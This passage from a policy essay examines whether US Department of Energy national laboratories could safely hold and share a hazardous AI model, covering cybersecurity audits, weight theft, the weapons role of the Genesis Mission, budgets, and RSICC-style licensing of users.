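The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) lists 33 findings for the following year, 13 of them repeats. *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), also from the Inspector General, reports that outside auditors found outdated security terms in DOE's contracts and no complete inventory of its information systems. A custodian has to know where every copy of a model is, which is difficult for a department that lacks a full list of its systems. MeriTalk reported that DOE also had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity as of December 2025.

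NNSA has a better record of fixing what auditors find. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) describes gaps in how the agency and its contractors managed risks to their computers, including those used to design weapons. Three of seven contractors did not think their contracts required them to check their subcontractors' security. NNSA has since carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations.

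The list of known government failings is long partly because DOE has inspectors who publish their findings every year. AI companies have no equivalent. A fair comparison would require the same inspectors to spend a year inside a company, where they might well find unpatched servers too. The audits show that DOE's unclassified systems are not safe enough for a dangerous model, but not whether a company's systems are safer.

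### More partners, more ways in

The Genesis Mission connects these networks to many others. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that every new partner or cloud service gives attackers another way in. As the laboratories harden their own systems, attackers have more reason to target the weakest partner.

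Suppose each partner independently has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one breach that year is 38% with the 24 organizations that had signed agreements by January 2026, and 76% with the 70 partners that the mission had by December. But a thief gets only what the breached partner holds. The extra risk to a model's weights is real if ten partners have copies, though adding a university to the cloud need not make the weights much easier to steal if one laboratory keeps the only copy.

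CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that has used stolen API keys to collect data from cloud accounts. The tokens for DOE's model gateway work much like those keys. Someone with a stolen token could query the models under a scientist's name, and DOE would see what looked like ordinary research. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for the American Science Cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

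CSIS also warns of nuclear escalation. Suppose Chinese hackers break into a laboratory's AI system to steal a company's unreleased model. The laboratory also maintains nuclear weapons, and some of its unclassified systems support that work. American officials who can't tell what the hackers are after might mistake the theft for preparation for an attack on the arsenal, and retaliate much more strongly than if the hackers had robbed a company in San Francisco. CSIS acknowledges that the prospect of such retaliation could also deter some attackers.

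The SharePoint breach was a partial test of how officials react to an intrusion. Hackers entered the nuclear weapons agency's network, Microsoft publicly linked Chinese groups to the wider campaign, and no public crisis followed. That makes an automatic overreaction less likely, though officials might have been less calm during a confrontation over Taiwan, or if the hackers had reached a machine like Venado.

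One remedy is to keep the model away from the weapons laboratories. An intrusion at Argonne, which belongs to the Office of Science, would be harder to mistake for nuclear reconnaissance. But Argonne's AI service already has users at all three weapons laboratories, so the separation is incomplete. Another drawback is that the weapons laboratories have the most experience guarding secrets.

### Can a busy model stay behind the air gap?

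The laboratories would presumably keep a dangerous model in their air-gapped core, which the public record suggests has held up much better than its surroundings. Lee had authorized access, as did the subcontractor's employee and the Sandia lecturer, and the SharePoint hackers apparently got no further than unclassified systems.

The public record may, however, make the core look more secure than it is. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and several of its experts said that the public never hears of the great majority of top-level state attacks. Air gaps can also fail. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a memory stick.

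The larger difficulty is that the core is safe partly because so few people use it. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, as saying that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. AI developers have nothing comparable to cryptographers' decades of evidence that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it, and researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by querying it. The slow line out of an enclave would not stop a thief from training an imitation on the model's answers, because the line is meant to carry those answers.

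RAND makes an exception to full isolation for models in production use, and says more research is needed before such models can meet SL5. The SL5 Task Force avoids the problem by designing mainly for companies that use their best models internally to automate AI research. Neither has a finished design for a model that thousands of outside scientists could query.

A laboratory could still let outsiders send questions into the core by a slower route. Staff would check a batch of questions, carry it across the air gap on a drive, run the model, and bring back the answers that a reviewer approved. This would probably work for the chemist with 500 candidate drugs, since her whole list would fit in one batch. It would not work for the biologists at Oak Ridge, because their AI needs new pictures every hour to catch a watering failure before the plants die.

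## Would the weapons mission take over the science?

The laboratories with the most practice at guarding secrets also design nuclear weapons. If they held a powerful scientific model, weapons work could gradually crowd out the medical and energy research that was supposed to justify public custody.

Critics use the word "militarization" for three changes that need not happen together. Weapons scientists could use the model, the weapons budget could pay for it, or the government could make its results secret. For example, the weapons budget has paid for research that anyone can read, and civilian laboratories sometimes do confidential work unrelated to weapons.

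### What weapons scientists would use it for

Weapons work has been part of the Genesis Mission from the start. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), which reprints DOE's launch announcement, lists energy, basic science and national security as the program's three goals. The national security goal includes keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable.

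In February 2026, DOE turned these goals into 26 challenges. Seven concern nuclear weapons and national security, and DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes what AI would do in each.

| Challenge | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Threat response | Combine radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports for nuclear emergency teams, cutting response times from days to hours |
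| Nonproliferation | Search satellite images, sensor data and public sources for signs of illicit nuclear activity |
| Forensics | Work out where a nuclear sample or the debris from a bomb came from |
| Historic data | Turn eight decades of notes, drawings and photographs, including records of nuclear tests, into data for simulations |
| Experiments | Schedule and steer experiments at NNSA's crowded research facilities |
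| Safety and production | Read safety rules, draft safety analyses and plan work, cutting the time for planning and paperwork by more than half |
| Design and manufacture | Connect the laboratories that design weapons with the plants that make them |

Threat response, nonproliferation and forensics mostly deal with other people's nuclear weapons and materials. The other four serve the American arsenal, as does an eighth challenge, on weapons materials, in which AI agents would invent and test ways to purify plutonium. Five of the 26 challenges therefore help the United States build or maintain its own weapons.

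The design and manufacture challenge is the most openly military. Suppose a designer at Livermore specifies a curved part that a plant's machines can't cut. If the plant discovers this only after it receives the drawings, the two sites may spend months exchanging revisions. DOE wants a simulation of the whole weapons complex that would flag the problem while the designer was still drawing, and the department promises new weapons "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost".

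Herbert Lin, who studies security policy at Stanford, finds most of this less dramatic than it sounds. In Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, he describes a spectrum of uses from stupid, such as letting an AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, to benign, such as having one correct the grammar of a policy memo. He says nobody in government is proposing to let AI make launch decisions. The Genesis plans lie in between, and he regards them as the next step in a long history of using computers for weapons work.

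Lin's bigger worry is that people will treat AI as an oracle when they have to judge an actual or possible attack. That risk makes forensics more dangerous than its defensive purpose suggests. In its description of the challenge, DOE says that faster tracing would deter attackers by "leading to decisive American retribution". Engineers have a good chance of catching a weapons design tool's mistakes in later tests, but the president may have only hours to question a forensic result that blames the wrong country for a nuclear explosion. DOE does call for expert oversight and uncertainty estimates, which would matter more in forensics than in any of the weapons-building challenges.

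The safety paperwork also deserves attention. Tri-Valley CAREs, a citizens' group that monitors Livermore, warns that an AI could miss a hazard or misstate a requirement, leaving workers with the wrong protective equipment. The group also expects pressure to run experiments faster than staffing, maintenance and waste handling allow. DOE says its tools would keep a record of every search and decision for experts to check, but people trying to halve their planning time may not check very much of it.

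Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that DOE was a sensible place for the Genesis Mission because it already had the laboratories and computers. Sokhansanj thinks the challenges outside the security group are more relevant to national security than they look. Particle accelerators can help explain how particles behave inside a weapon, and advances in synthetic biology could suggest ways to make bioweapons. Sokhansanj wants DOE to spend some of the program's resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity.

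If Sokhansanj is right, sorting projects by subject is not enough to separate civilian from military science. A rule would have to be based on what each user is trying to do, which is harder to check.

### The list grows

By July 2026 there were 33 challenges, and more than 15 agencies had joined. The new Department of Energy (DOE) list adds a challenge on designing conventional and nuclear weapons, which DOE will pursue with the Pentagon. AI would set up simulations, plan tests and pick out the results that experts most need to see, and DOE hopes to shorten development "from years to months". The list also combines several earlier weapons challenges into one.

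By this count, challenges that directly serve American weapons fell from five of 26 to three of 33. Most of the drop comes from the merger rather than a retreat from weapons work, and the new challenge extends the program to conventional weapons. The headings are also a poor guide to the program's weapons work. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts weapon design under "Building American Industrial Strength", next to microelectronics and biomanufacturing, while DOE's list puts it under protection from emerging threats.

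Some of the additions are plainly civilian, including childhood cancer, veterans' health and the search for new uses for existing drugs. Others are defensive and resemble what Sokhansanj asked for, such as early detection of biological threats and better ways to check what software really does.

The research awards DOE announced in July also lean toward civilian science. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, Livermore leads ten of the projects and takes part in 19 others. The ten it leads cover subjects such as particle physics, fusion targets, materials and quantum technology. Universities lead most of the rest.

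But NNSA has other ways to use the Platform. Gil, the mission's director, said the agency would combine the shared AI infrastructure with research on its own problems, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026). When NNSA asked outsiders for ideas soon after the launch, it named faster nuclear weapons development and stronger nonproliferation work as aims. The open competition is therefore good evidence that civilian science has a place on the Platform, but not of how much weapons scientists use it. Neither list of challenges gives the shares of computing time that go to civilian and weapons work, which would settle the question.

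A takeover would also mean that the Genesis Mission had changed what the laboratories do, and there is little evidence of that so far. DOE drew most of the original 26 challenges from research already under way at the laboratories, according to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The weapons laboratories would probably have applied AI to warheads even without an executive order.

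### Who pays

Fiscal 2026 is the latest year with a full budget. Congress has so far funded 2027 only through a stopgap that expires on December 11 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

For 2026, Congress gave NNSA $25.4 billion and the Office of Science $8.25 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). NNSA received about three times as much. Its budget also covers nonproliferation and naval reactors, but the weapons account alone, at $20.4 billion, was about two and a half times the Office of Science's budget. Some sources put the science total at $8.4 billion because they include money that Congress moved from an older infrastructure law, but the difference barely changes the comparison.

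The president's request for 2027 would raise NNSA's budget 29% and cut the Office of Science's 13%, widening the gap to more than four and a half to one. The House Appropriations Committee recommended a 7% increase for NNSA.

AI takes up only a small part of either budget. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $117 million of AI work in the Office of Science's computing program for 2026 and $65 million in its program for chemistry, materials and related fields. Together these are 2.2% of the office's budget, and its other programs also fund AI work.

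NNSA's share is harder to estimate. A 2025 law gave the agency $115 million specifically to speed up its nuclear security work with AI. Spread over four years, that would be about 0.1% of its annual budget. The real share is probably higher because NNSA also pays for AI through its ordinary computing programs. Livermore alone was due $238 million in 2026 from the program that funds weapons simulation, and that money can pay for staff and computers that also do AI work.

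The difference in size matters more than the exact shares, because NNSA could match the two science programs' AI spending with 0.7% of its budget. If AI became as important to weapons work as DOE's challenges suggest, NNSA could easily become the largest customer for the laboratories' AI experts, even if nobody decided to militarize the science.

A customer that large can change what scientists choose to study. Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that the Genesis Mission's priorities already come from national security and industrial competition rather than from the scientific community. That is largely true of the goals in the launch announcement, but less true of the individual projects, because many of them began inside the laboratories. Agencies other than DOE now contribute grants and data, so a cancer researcher on the Platform may depend on health funding and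 never deal with NNSA.

### What becomes secret

Tri-Valley CAREs makes the most detailed argument that weapons work and open science are already hard to tell apart. The group calculates that about 89% of Livermore's 2027 budget request is for nuclear weapons activities, and it infers that most of the laboratory's AI work also relates to weapons.

The budget figure doesn't prove that, because a laboratory can divide its AI spending differently from the rest of its budget. The group argues more convincingly that the projects overlap with weapons work. Livermore's National Ignition Facility fires lasers at tiny fuel capsules, producing conditions like those in an exploding weapon, so an AI that helps make better capsules for fusion energy research could also help with weapons experiments. Projects on advanced manufacturing and dense, hot matter could serve both purposes too. Even a project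 that publishes all its results can leave the laboratory with better models, faster computers and more experienced staff, all of which Livermore can then use for work on warheads.

This shows that open science helps the weapons program, but not that the weapons program harms open science, since the program can also benefit it. Whether it does is difficult for outsiders to judge. Livermore's announcement of the projects did not disclose how much money each would get, which facilities it would use, whether it would need new equipment or buildings, or how it would affect energy, water, hazardous materials and waste. Tri-Valley CAREs wants DOE and Livermore to publish this information, along with the companies involved and any links to classified programs, before the work goes ahead.

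Most of those requests seem reasonable for projects that DOE presents as open science. Describing links to classified work could be sensitive, but the laboratory could at least state whether such links exist.

Tri-Valley CAREs also points out that information can disappear from public view without anyone classifying it. Residents near Livermore have traditionally relied on safety analyses, cleanup reports and meeting minutes. If an AI contributes to a safety decision, the reasons may instead be in a contractor's software or in unpublished model outputs.

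Classification can also keep improvements from reaching civilian scientists. Suppose Oak Ridge trains an open model that predicts how metals behave, and Livermore copies it onto a closed network and retrains it on warhead data. The retrained model may also be better at predicting the behavior of ordinary aircraft alloys, but Livermore can't send it back because the weights may now contain weapons secrets. Civilian scientists might still benefit from new training methods, and DOE says it wants the tools built for weapons experiments to help the aerospace and drug industries too.

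The historic data challenge could make this worse. It would put records of classified tests and unclassified nuclear research into one archive, with access controls for different levels of secrecy, and any model trained on the whole archive would be classified. DOE argues that a searchable archive would make nuclear stewardship more transparent, and the archive might well help officials find old documents that no longer need protection.

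### The computing center in Michigan

A dispute in Michigan shows how these concerns arise when a university tries to share a project with a weapons laboratory. In 2024 the University of Michigan and Los Alamos announced plans for a $1.25 billion computing center, which they want to build in Ypsilanti Township, outside the university's campus.

The plan includes some physical separation. Michigan Engineering's *U-Michigan announces most advanced AI research complex with historic Los Alamos alliance* (2025) describes two facilities, one that Los Alamos would use for national security research and an academic center where faculty, students and others from across the state could work with Los Alamos scientists on subjects such as materials and energy. The university expected the center to be fully operational in 2030.

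University officials emphasize the academic half. In The University Record's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility*, they mention drug discovery, new cancer treatments and street-level flood forecasts.

In January 2026, a student reporter asked Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, whether the laboratory would use its part of the University of Michigan data center for nuclear weapons research. The Michigan Daily's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center to be used for nuclear weapons research* (2026) reports that he said yes. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) adds that the research would include work on plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and that one of the center's two computers would be reserved for restricted weapons data.

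Some of the strongest criticism came from the university's own science and technology policy program, which warned in August that the partnership would tie Michigan to the nuclear weapons program even if many researchers worked on other problems. University of Michigan STPP (2026) argues that security agencies fund apparently unrelated research because they expect it to help their own missions eventually. Scientists then adjust their work to fit what the agencies will pay for, and the whole field gradually changes direction. *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization* (Epperson, 2026) reports that opponents in the township had put up yard signs by September.

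The university and its critics are partly addressing different concerns. Using two separate computers can keep weapons data away from students, and a student who models floods on the academic machine is not doing weapons work. But the separation doesn't reduce the influence of Los Alamos's money or professors' growing dependence on its scientists as partners. The policy program's forecast is plausible, though nobody can test it until the center has been running for several years.

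### What the weapons laboratories give to science

Fourteen of the 17 national laboratories don't design nuclear weapons. A model at Argonne or Berkeley would be among scientists who mostly work on things other than weapons and whose careers depend on publishing. Critics of the Genesis Mission often draw their examples from Livermore and Los Alamos, where weapons work and science overlap most, and those examples apply much less to the other laboratories.

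Even the weapons laboratories have an impressive record in open science. Two Los Alamos physicists, Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines, detected the neutrino in 1956. GenBank, the public database of genetic sequences that biologists use worldwide, began at Los Alamos in 1982. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility at Livermore produced the first controlled fusion reaction that released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. The weapons budget paid for the facility, and Livermore announced the result publicly within days.

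These examples are good evidence that weapons money doesn't always lead to secrecy. They are weaker evidence of how a lab would handle a hazardous AI, because the scientists in these cases could publish their findings without giving anyone a dangerous new tool.

Defensive work also depends on people who understand weapons. Investigators trying to reconstruct a bomb from its debris after a nuclear explosion would need to know how bombs work. The NNSA experts who helped Anthropic recognize dangerous questions about nuclear weapons needed the same knowledge. A custodian that refused to work with weapons scientists would be worse at finding some of the dangers in its own model.

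When science and weapons work compete, an agency with a weapons mission will usually put that mission first, as Congress expects it to. Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, calls it "a fantastic science organization" in GovCIO's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*, but also says that it has to deliver for the warfighter. Open research projects lost access to Venado when Los Alamos moved the machine to classified work. If civilian scientists need guaranteed access, the guarantee has to be in writing.

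### What a real separation would require

Separation needs at least five safeguards, because each closes a route that the others leave open.

| Safeguard | What it would have to do | Nearest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Set out in law which military uses are off limits | CERN's founding treaty |
| Budget line | Pay for the model from a civilian account | The Office of Science's separate budget |
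| Site | Keep the model on its own machines and network | Oak Ridge's secure enclave for veterans' health data |
| Staff | Stop people from working for both missions at once | Separate contractors at most laboratories |
| Outside board | Inspect records of use and approve any change of purpose | Proposals for a civilian board over government AI projects |

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the clearest charter. Under its 1953 treaty, it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results. CERN can prove that it follows the ban on military work largely because outsiders can read its results. The custodian of a hazardous model would have to keep some results secret, so it would need another way to prove that none were for weapons.

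A ban in the charter would also be difficult to word. A ban on all military work would exclude forensics and the detection of bioweapons, which most people would probably want to keep. A narrower ban on designing, testing and producing weapons would allow both. A charter can control who uses the model and for what, but it has little control over what people later do with the knowledge. Neither ban, for example, could stop a weapons scientist from reading a civilian chemist's published paper.

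Money would be the easiest part to separate on paper, since Congress already funds the Office of Science and NNSA through different accounts. But the Genesis Mission is deliberately bringing the two organizations closer together. It assigns challenges to joint teams from DOE's offices and NNSA, with "shared governance" and common standards (Department of Energy, 2026). This makes sense if the goal is to spread good tools quickly, but a scientist paid from the civilian account may then spend the week on a problem that NNSA chose.

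Oak Ridge's work with the Department of Veterans Affairs suggests that a separate site could work. According to DOE's July list, the laboratory has worked with the department since 2016 and holds copies of its clinical records and genetic data in a secure enclave with access to the Frontier supercomputer. The collaboration has trained AI models on the clinical text and produced more than 50 scientific publications on topics including suicide prevention, prostate cancer and heart failure. This shows that a laboratory under the Office of Science can guard sensitive data and still publish useful research, without treating either as a weapons secret. But the enclave protects patients' privacy, and DOE would have to strengthen it considerably before it could hold a model that foreign governments badly wanted to steal.

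Staff are the hardest to separate because they carry knowledge from one project to the next. A strict ban on moving between missions would also deprive the custodian of the weapons experts it needs for testing. A sensible compromise would let those experts examine the model for dangers on a fixed, supervised assignment but bar them from using it for their own weapons projects, though they would still remember what they had learned.

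The outside board would have to enforce the rest. Some of its members would need clearances to inspect secret queries, and none should work for DOE or its contractors. The board could publish how much computing time went to weapons, defense and civilian research each year without revealing any queries. It could also have the power to block a transfer from open to classified use, so a laboratory director couldn't make that decision alone.

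DOE has separate budgets, separate sites and a working example of confidential civilian computing, but it has not combined them into an institution that is off limits to weapons work. The Platform is based on an executive order rather than a civilian charter, and national security is one of its stated purposes. Adding a civilian charter and an outside board would cost far less than a new supercomputer, but DOE would have to give up some control over how it uses its own machines.

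## How would civilian scientists use the model?

If DOE guaranteed civilian scientists access to a hazardous model, it would still have to decide which scientists to admit. The laboratories already have two ways of choosing. User facilities make outsiders compete for time on expensive instruments, and a center at Oak Ridge licenses hazardous nuclear software to people it has screened. Licensing is probably the better starting point for an AI model.

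### Competing for an instrument

The DOE Office of Science has 27 user facilities, which serve nearly 39,000 people a year, according to its *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. A scientist writes a proposal, outside experts review it, and the facility gives time to the best projects. Scientists pay nothing if they plan to publish their results, but those who want to keep them private, usually companies, pay the full cost.

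Many users of national laboratory facilities work remotely. EMSL, an environmental and molecular science facility at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, had 599 users in fiscal 2025. According to EMSL's *User and Proposal Statistics* (2026), 504 of them worked remotely and 76 worked on site. Thirteen users came from industry.

The fastest computers are the hardest instruments to get access to. The INCITE program allocates up to 60% of the time on Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, and researchers anywhere in the world may apply. Panels of international experts spend four months judging the proposals, while laboratory staff check that each team's software is ready for the machines. INCITE accepted 75 of 143 proposals (52%) for 2026 (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2026). Two years earlier, it had accepted 75 of 108 (69%), according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards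 Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*.

The 2026 applicants asked for more than 141 million node-hours. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. Frontier, Aurora and a smaller Argonne machine have about 21,000 nodes. If every node ran all year without a fault, INCITE's 60% share would be about 110 million node-hours, so applicants wanted at least a quarter more than the program could give them.

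Scientists can also get computing time outside INCITE. A second DOE program distributes another 10% to 30% of the time on each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), and laboratory directors can grant smaller amounts at any time. But INCITE is slow. Proposals for 2027 were due on June 15, 2026, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026). If the next round keeps the same schedule, a scientist who had an idea in July 2026 would have to wait until January 2028 for INCITE time, and a frontier model would probably be out of date by then.

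This system suits a supercomputer better than it would suit a model that answers questions. One 2026 project, on a protein of the AIDS virus, received 1,228,800 node-hours, or all of Frontier for about five days. If a question to a large model occupied eight nodes for ten seconds (both numbers are invented), the same award would cover about 55 million questions. Agents that work for days would use far more, and their users might still have to compete. But a chemist with a few hundred questions would use almost no computing time, so there is little reason to make her compete for it.

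INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* also makes potential scientific impact the main basis for awards. That is the wrong test for catching dangerous proposals, because an excellent proposal can be dangerous and the dull ones that reviewers reject are usually harmless.

Offering free use in return for publication would also cause problems. Suppose the laboratory withholds the 12 most dangerous results from the chemist's list of 500 candidate drugs. She can't publish the whole list, but she didn't choose to keep it private. It would be unreasonable to charge her the full cost, as if she were a drug company protecting a product. A custodian would need a third category for results that the scientist would publish if she could.

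### Who got into the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission made access to its Platform part of a much tougher competition. There were 278 winners among more than 5,000 applications, a success rate of about 5.6%, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Including the awards that DOE announced in October raises the rate to just under 6%. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that the response was the largest to any DOE funding opportunity up to that time.

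The 342 institutions on the winning teams include 157 companies, 142 universities, 16 national laboratories and 13 nonprofits. The United States has nearly 4,000 colleges and universities, so fewer than 4% of them are on a winning team. The winners are also concentrated. The University of California reported that its campuses and its three affiliated national laboratories lead 40 of the 278 projects, or one in seven.

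*The Genesis Mission*, by the consulting firm Everglade, reports that more than 800 institutions applied. If that is right, up to 43% of them won a place on at least one project, although only about 6% of applications succeeded. Large universities and laboratories presumably submitted dozens of applications each. The comparison is rough because the 800 may not include every partner on every team.

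The Genesis Mission's application rules favored scientists with connections. According to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026), teams seeking a small award had to include at least two of a national laboratory, a university and a company, and teams seeking a large one needed all three. A professor at a small college with no such partner could not apply. This requirement makes little sense as a condition for asking a model questions, though it may be sensible for choosing research projects worth up to $15 million. Even selected teams were not guaranteed access, because the Department of Energy reserved the right to drop them "for any reason" before funding them.

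The scientists who lost out can still buy similar models from companies. If a laboratory held the only copy of a model, they would have no substitute.

The executive order also requires DOE to vet every user, but so far the competition has kept out far more scientists than vetting could have. The Oak Ridge center screens everyone who requests nuclear software, yet over decades it has supplied 266 universities, nearly twice as many as the Genesis Mission has admitted.

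### How Oak Ridge licenses a hazardous code

The center is the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC), which opened in 1962. Its most popular product is MCNP, a program from Los Alamos that follows simulated particles one at a time through a material. At each collision, MCNP uses random numbers to determine whether the particle bounces off an atom, is absorbed by it or splits it. The averages over millions of particles show how much radiation would get through a wall, or whether a stack of uranium would start a chain reaction. Engineers use MCNP to design shielding, and medical physicists use it to calculate doses. It could also help someone design a bomb, or a reactor to make plutonium for one, so DOE controls its export.

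RSICC licenses its software to individuals, one at a time:

1. The applicant registers with a name, an employer, a work email address and every citizenship held. Gmail addresses are not acceptable.
2. The applicant agrees to a license and an export agreement, promising not to pass the software on or use it for military purposes without government approval.
3. The applicant chooses a program and explains, in the first person, what it is for. One acceptable purpose is checking the safety of commercial reactor fuel in storage and transport.
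4. RSICC checks the employer against the government's lists of barred organizations and puts the request through export-control and nonproliferation reviews.
5. If the request passes, RSICC sends the software and keeps a record of who has it.

The license covers one person, one version, one employer and one purpose. Someone who changes jobs has to apply again and prove that the old copy is gone, for instance with photographs of the broken disks. RSICC also requires a license for anyone who maintains a shared computer that holds the software, even if they never use the software themselves. The computer's operator must send in a list of users every year. Universities may add their own checks. Purdue, for example, asks for the license, the export agreement and the approval email before it lets anyone use the copy on its central server.

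All this takes less time than INCITE. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* tells students to expect to wait about two weeks if they prepare the request properly, and longer around the start of the academic year, when RSICC gets the most requests. Non-US citizens may wait longer if they ask for the source code, the readable version that a programmer can alter, because NNSA has to approve most of those requests. Disks sent abroad by airmail can take six to eight weeks, though RSICC now delivers most software by download.

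RSICC charges $940 for a standard request and $1,182 for one that needs a fuller review. Nuclear engineering departments at US universities pay nothing.

RSICC sent out 5,027 software packages in fiscal 2024, about 3,000 of them copies of MCNP, according to Valentine's slides, *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024). More than a quarter of MCNP copies go to foreign organizations, according to the center's published overview, *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024). Screening has therefore not limited MCNP to a small group of insiders.

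It is harder to tell whether screening has kept MCNP out of the wrong hands. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, an earlier set of slides by Valentine (2023), credits the center with distributing more than 150,000 packages "without issue". The slides also mention that the FBI, DOE's inspector general and federal prosecutors have used its records to investigate customers. Those investigations suggest that the records are useful but that "without issue" is too generous. Most licensees also run MCNP on their own or their employers' computers, where RSICC can't see what they calculate or whether they have shared a copy.

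A second program, SCALE, shows the risk of releasing software first and restricting it later. DOE put SCALE under the same export rules as MCNP in February 2023. RSICC distributed more than 10,000 copies between 2010 and June 2023. The new rules could limit only further distribution, because copies already released could not be recalled.

RSICC's most useful idea for AI is its secure cloud server. Some applicants who are not allowed a copy of a program can pay $1,750 to run it there and receive only the results. A laboratory could offer a model in the same way. It could then record every question, which it could not do if it distributed copies, as RSICC ordinarily does.

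The use of a general model is harder to control than the use of MCNP, a radiation code. MCNP does one kind of calculation, so a user's statement of purpose covers most of what they could do with it. A general model can answer questions about batteries and nerve agents in the same conversation, so a custodian would need to filter the questions as well as screen the users.

Screening users is affordable. At RSICC's higher fee, part of which pays for maintaining the software collection, screening all 39,000 user-facility users would cost about $46 million. RSICC would need almost eight years to process that many requests at its 2024 rate, so the laboratories would have to hire more staff. Hiring them would be a much smaller problem than having cleared reviewers read every answer.

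### Three tiers of access

A laboratory could combine these methods and sort its models into three tiers.

| Tier | What the user gets | What the laboratory lets out | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | The weights, to run anywhere | Everything the model can do, permanently | People without the chips or skills to run it, unless somebody runs it for them |
| Screened remote queries | Answers from a model that stays at the laboratory | Answers that pass automatic filters, plus a few that a reviewer approves | People without an accepted purpose or affiliation, and citizens of some countries |
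| Cleared on-site use | Unfiltered answers in a guarded room | Only results that a reviewer approves | Nearly everyone without a security clearance, and people who can't travel |

The chemist might use all three. An open model could help her read the literature and plan how to make her compounds. She would then send the list of 500 to the remote service, which would rank 488 and hold back 12. A colleague with a security clearance could examine those 12 on site and perhaps tell her that one has a safer relative worth testing, without revealing why the original was dangerous.

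The remote and on-site tiers could use the same model with different filters. The open tier needs a less hazardous model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the filters.

Models should also move down the tiers as others publish equally capable ones. But a custodian gets the blame if something leaks and little credit for cures that come a year sooner, so it will tend to leave models in their current tiers. Regular reviews, say every six months, would force it to justify any delay in moving them.

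The same incentive could push too much work into the guarded room. Only about one in eight EMSL users works on site, and some of the others would never have applied if they had needed to travel. Getting a clearance is much harder than traveling, since the investigation often takes months and normally requires an employer or agency to sponsor it. Most chemists and biologists would be able to use a hazardous model only through the remote tier.

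### Small colleges, journalists and safety researchers

Small colleges could benefit from the remote tier if DOE separated the license from the grant. A biology teacher with a work email address and a clear purpose could then apply without partnering with a national laboratory or a company. The remaining obstacles would be the fee and the paperwork. Large universities have export-control offices to handle the paperwork. DOE could waive the fee, as RSICC does for nuclear engineers, and set aside some capacity for newcomers. INCITE already reserves 10% of its time for scientists within ten years of their doctorates.

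Journalists are harder to accommodate. RSICC lets people register as self-employed, so a similar system would not have to exclude freelancers automatically. The difficulty is the statement of purpose, because a reporter might want to find out whether the laboratory's model gives dangerous answers. That aim is legitimate, but the laboratory has an obvious reason to refuse the request.

Independent safety researchers have a more serious version of the same problem. They test a model by asking questions its filters are supposed to block, often thousands of times with small changes, and some of their methods require access to the weights. Open models allow all of this but are the least worrying ones to test. The remote tier would flag these researchers as attackers. The on-site tier could give them what they need, but people with clearances generally have to submit writing about such work for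 review before publishing it, and the reviewer might work for the institution they were criticizing.

A separate research license would solve part of this. A board outside DOE would approve each researcher, and the license would permit harmful test questions as long as the laboratory could record them. Researchers who needed the weights would work with them on site. The laboratory could remove a dangerous recipe from a paper but could not suppress the finding that its model had supplied one. A spy might apply, so the board would have to keep the number of licenses small and check applicants more thoroughly than RSICC does. Even a few dozen licenses would let people outside the laboratory test whether its filters worked.

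## What do limits on foreign scientists protect and cost?

A foreign scientist who wants to use a laboratory's model faces rules that do not apply to Americans. Congress has closed most of the three weapons laboratories to citizens of four countries, and a DOE order sets conditions for foreigners at all 17 laboratories. Congress and DOE wrote these rules mainly for visitors to buildings, so it is hard to tell how they apply to someone who queries a model from another state.

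### The bar at the weapons laboratories

In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, starting April 15, 2025. The ban also covers nuclear weapons plants and sites that support the Navy's reactors. Marco Rubio, then a senator, had proposed a similar ban for every national laboratory. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that Congress rejected that version and instead told DOE to update its screening of foreign visitors at all 17 laboratories.

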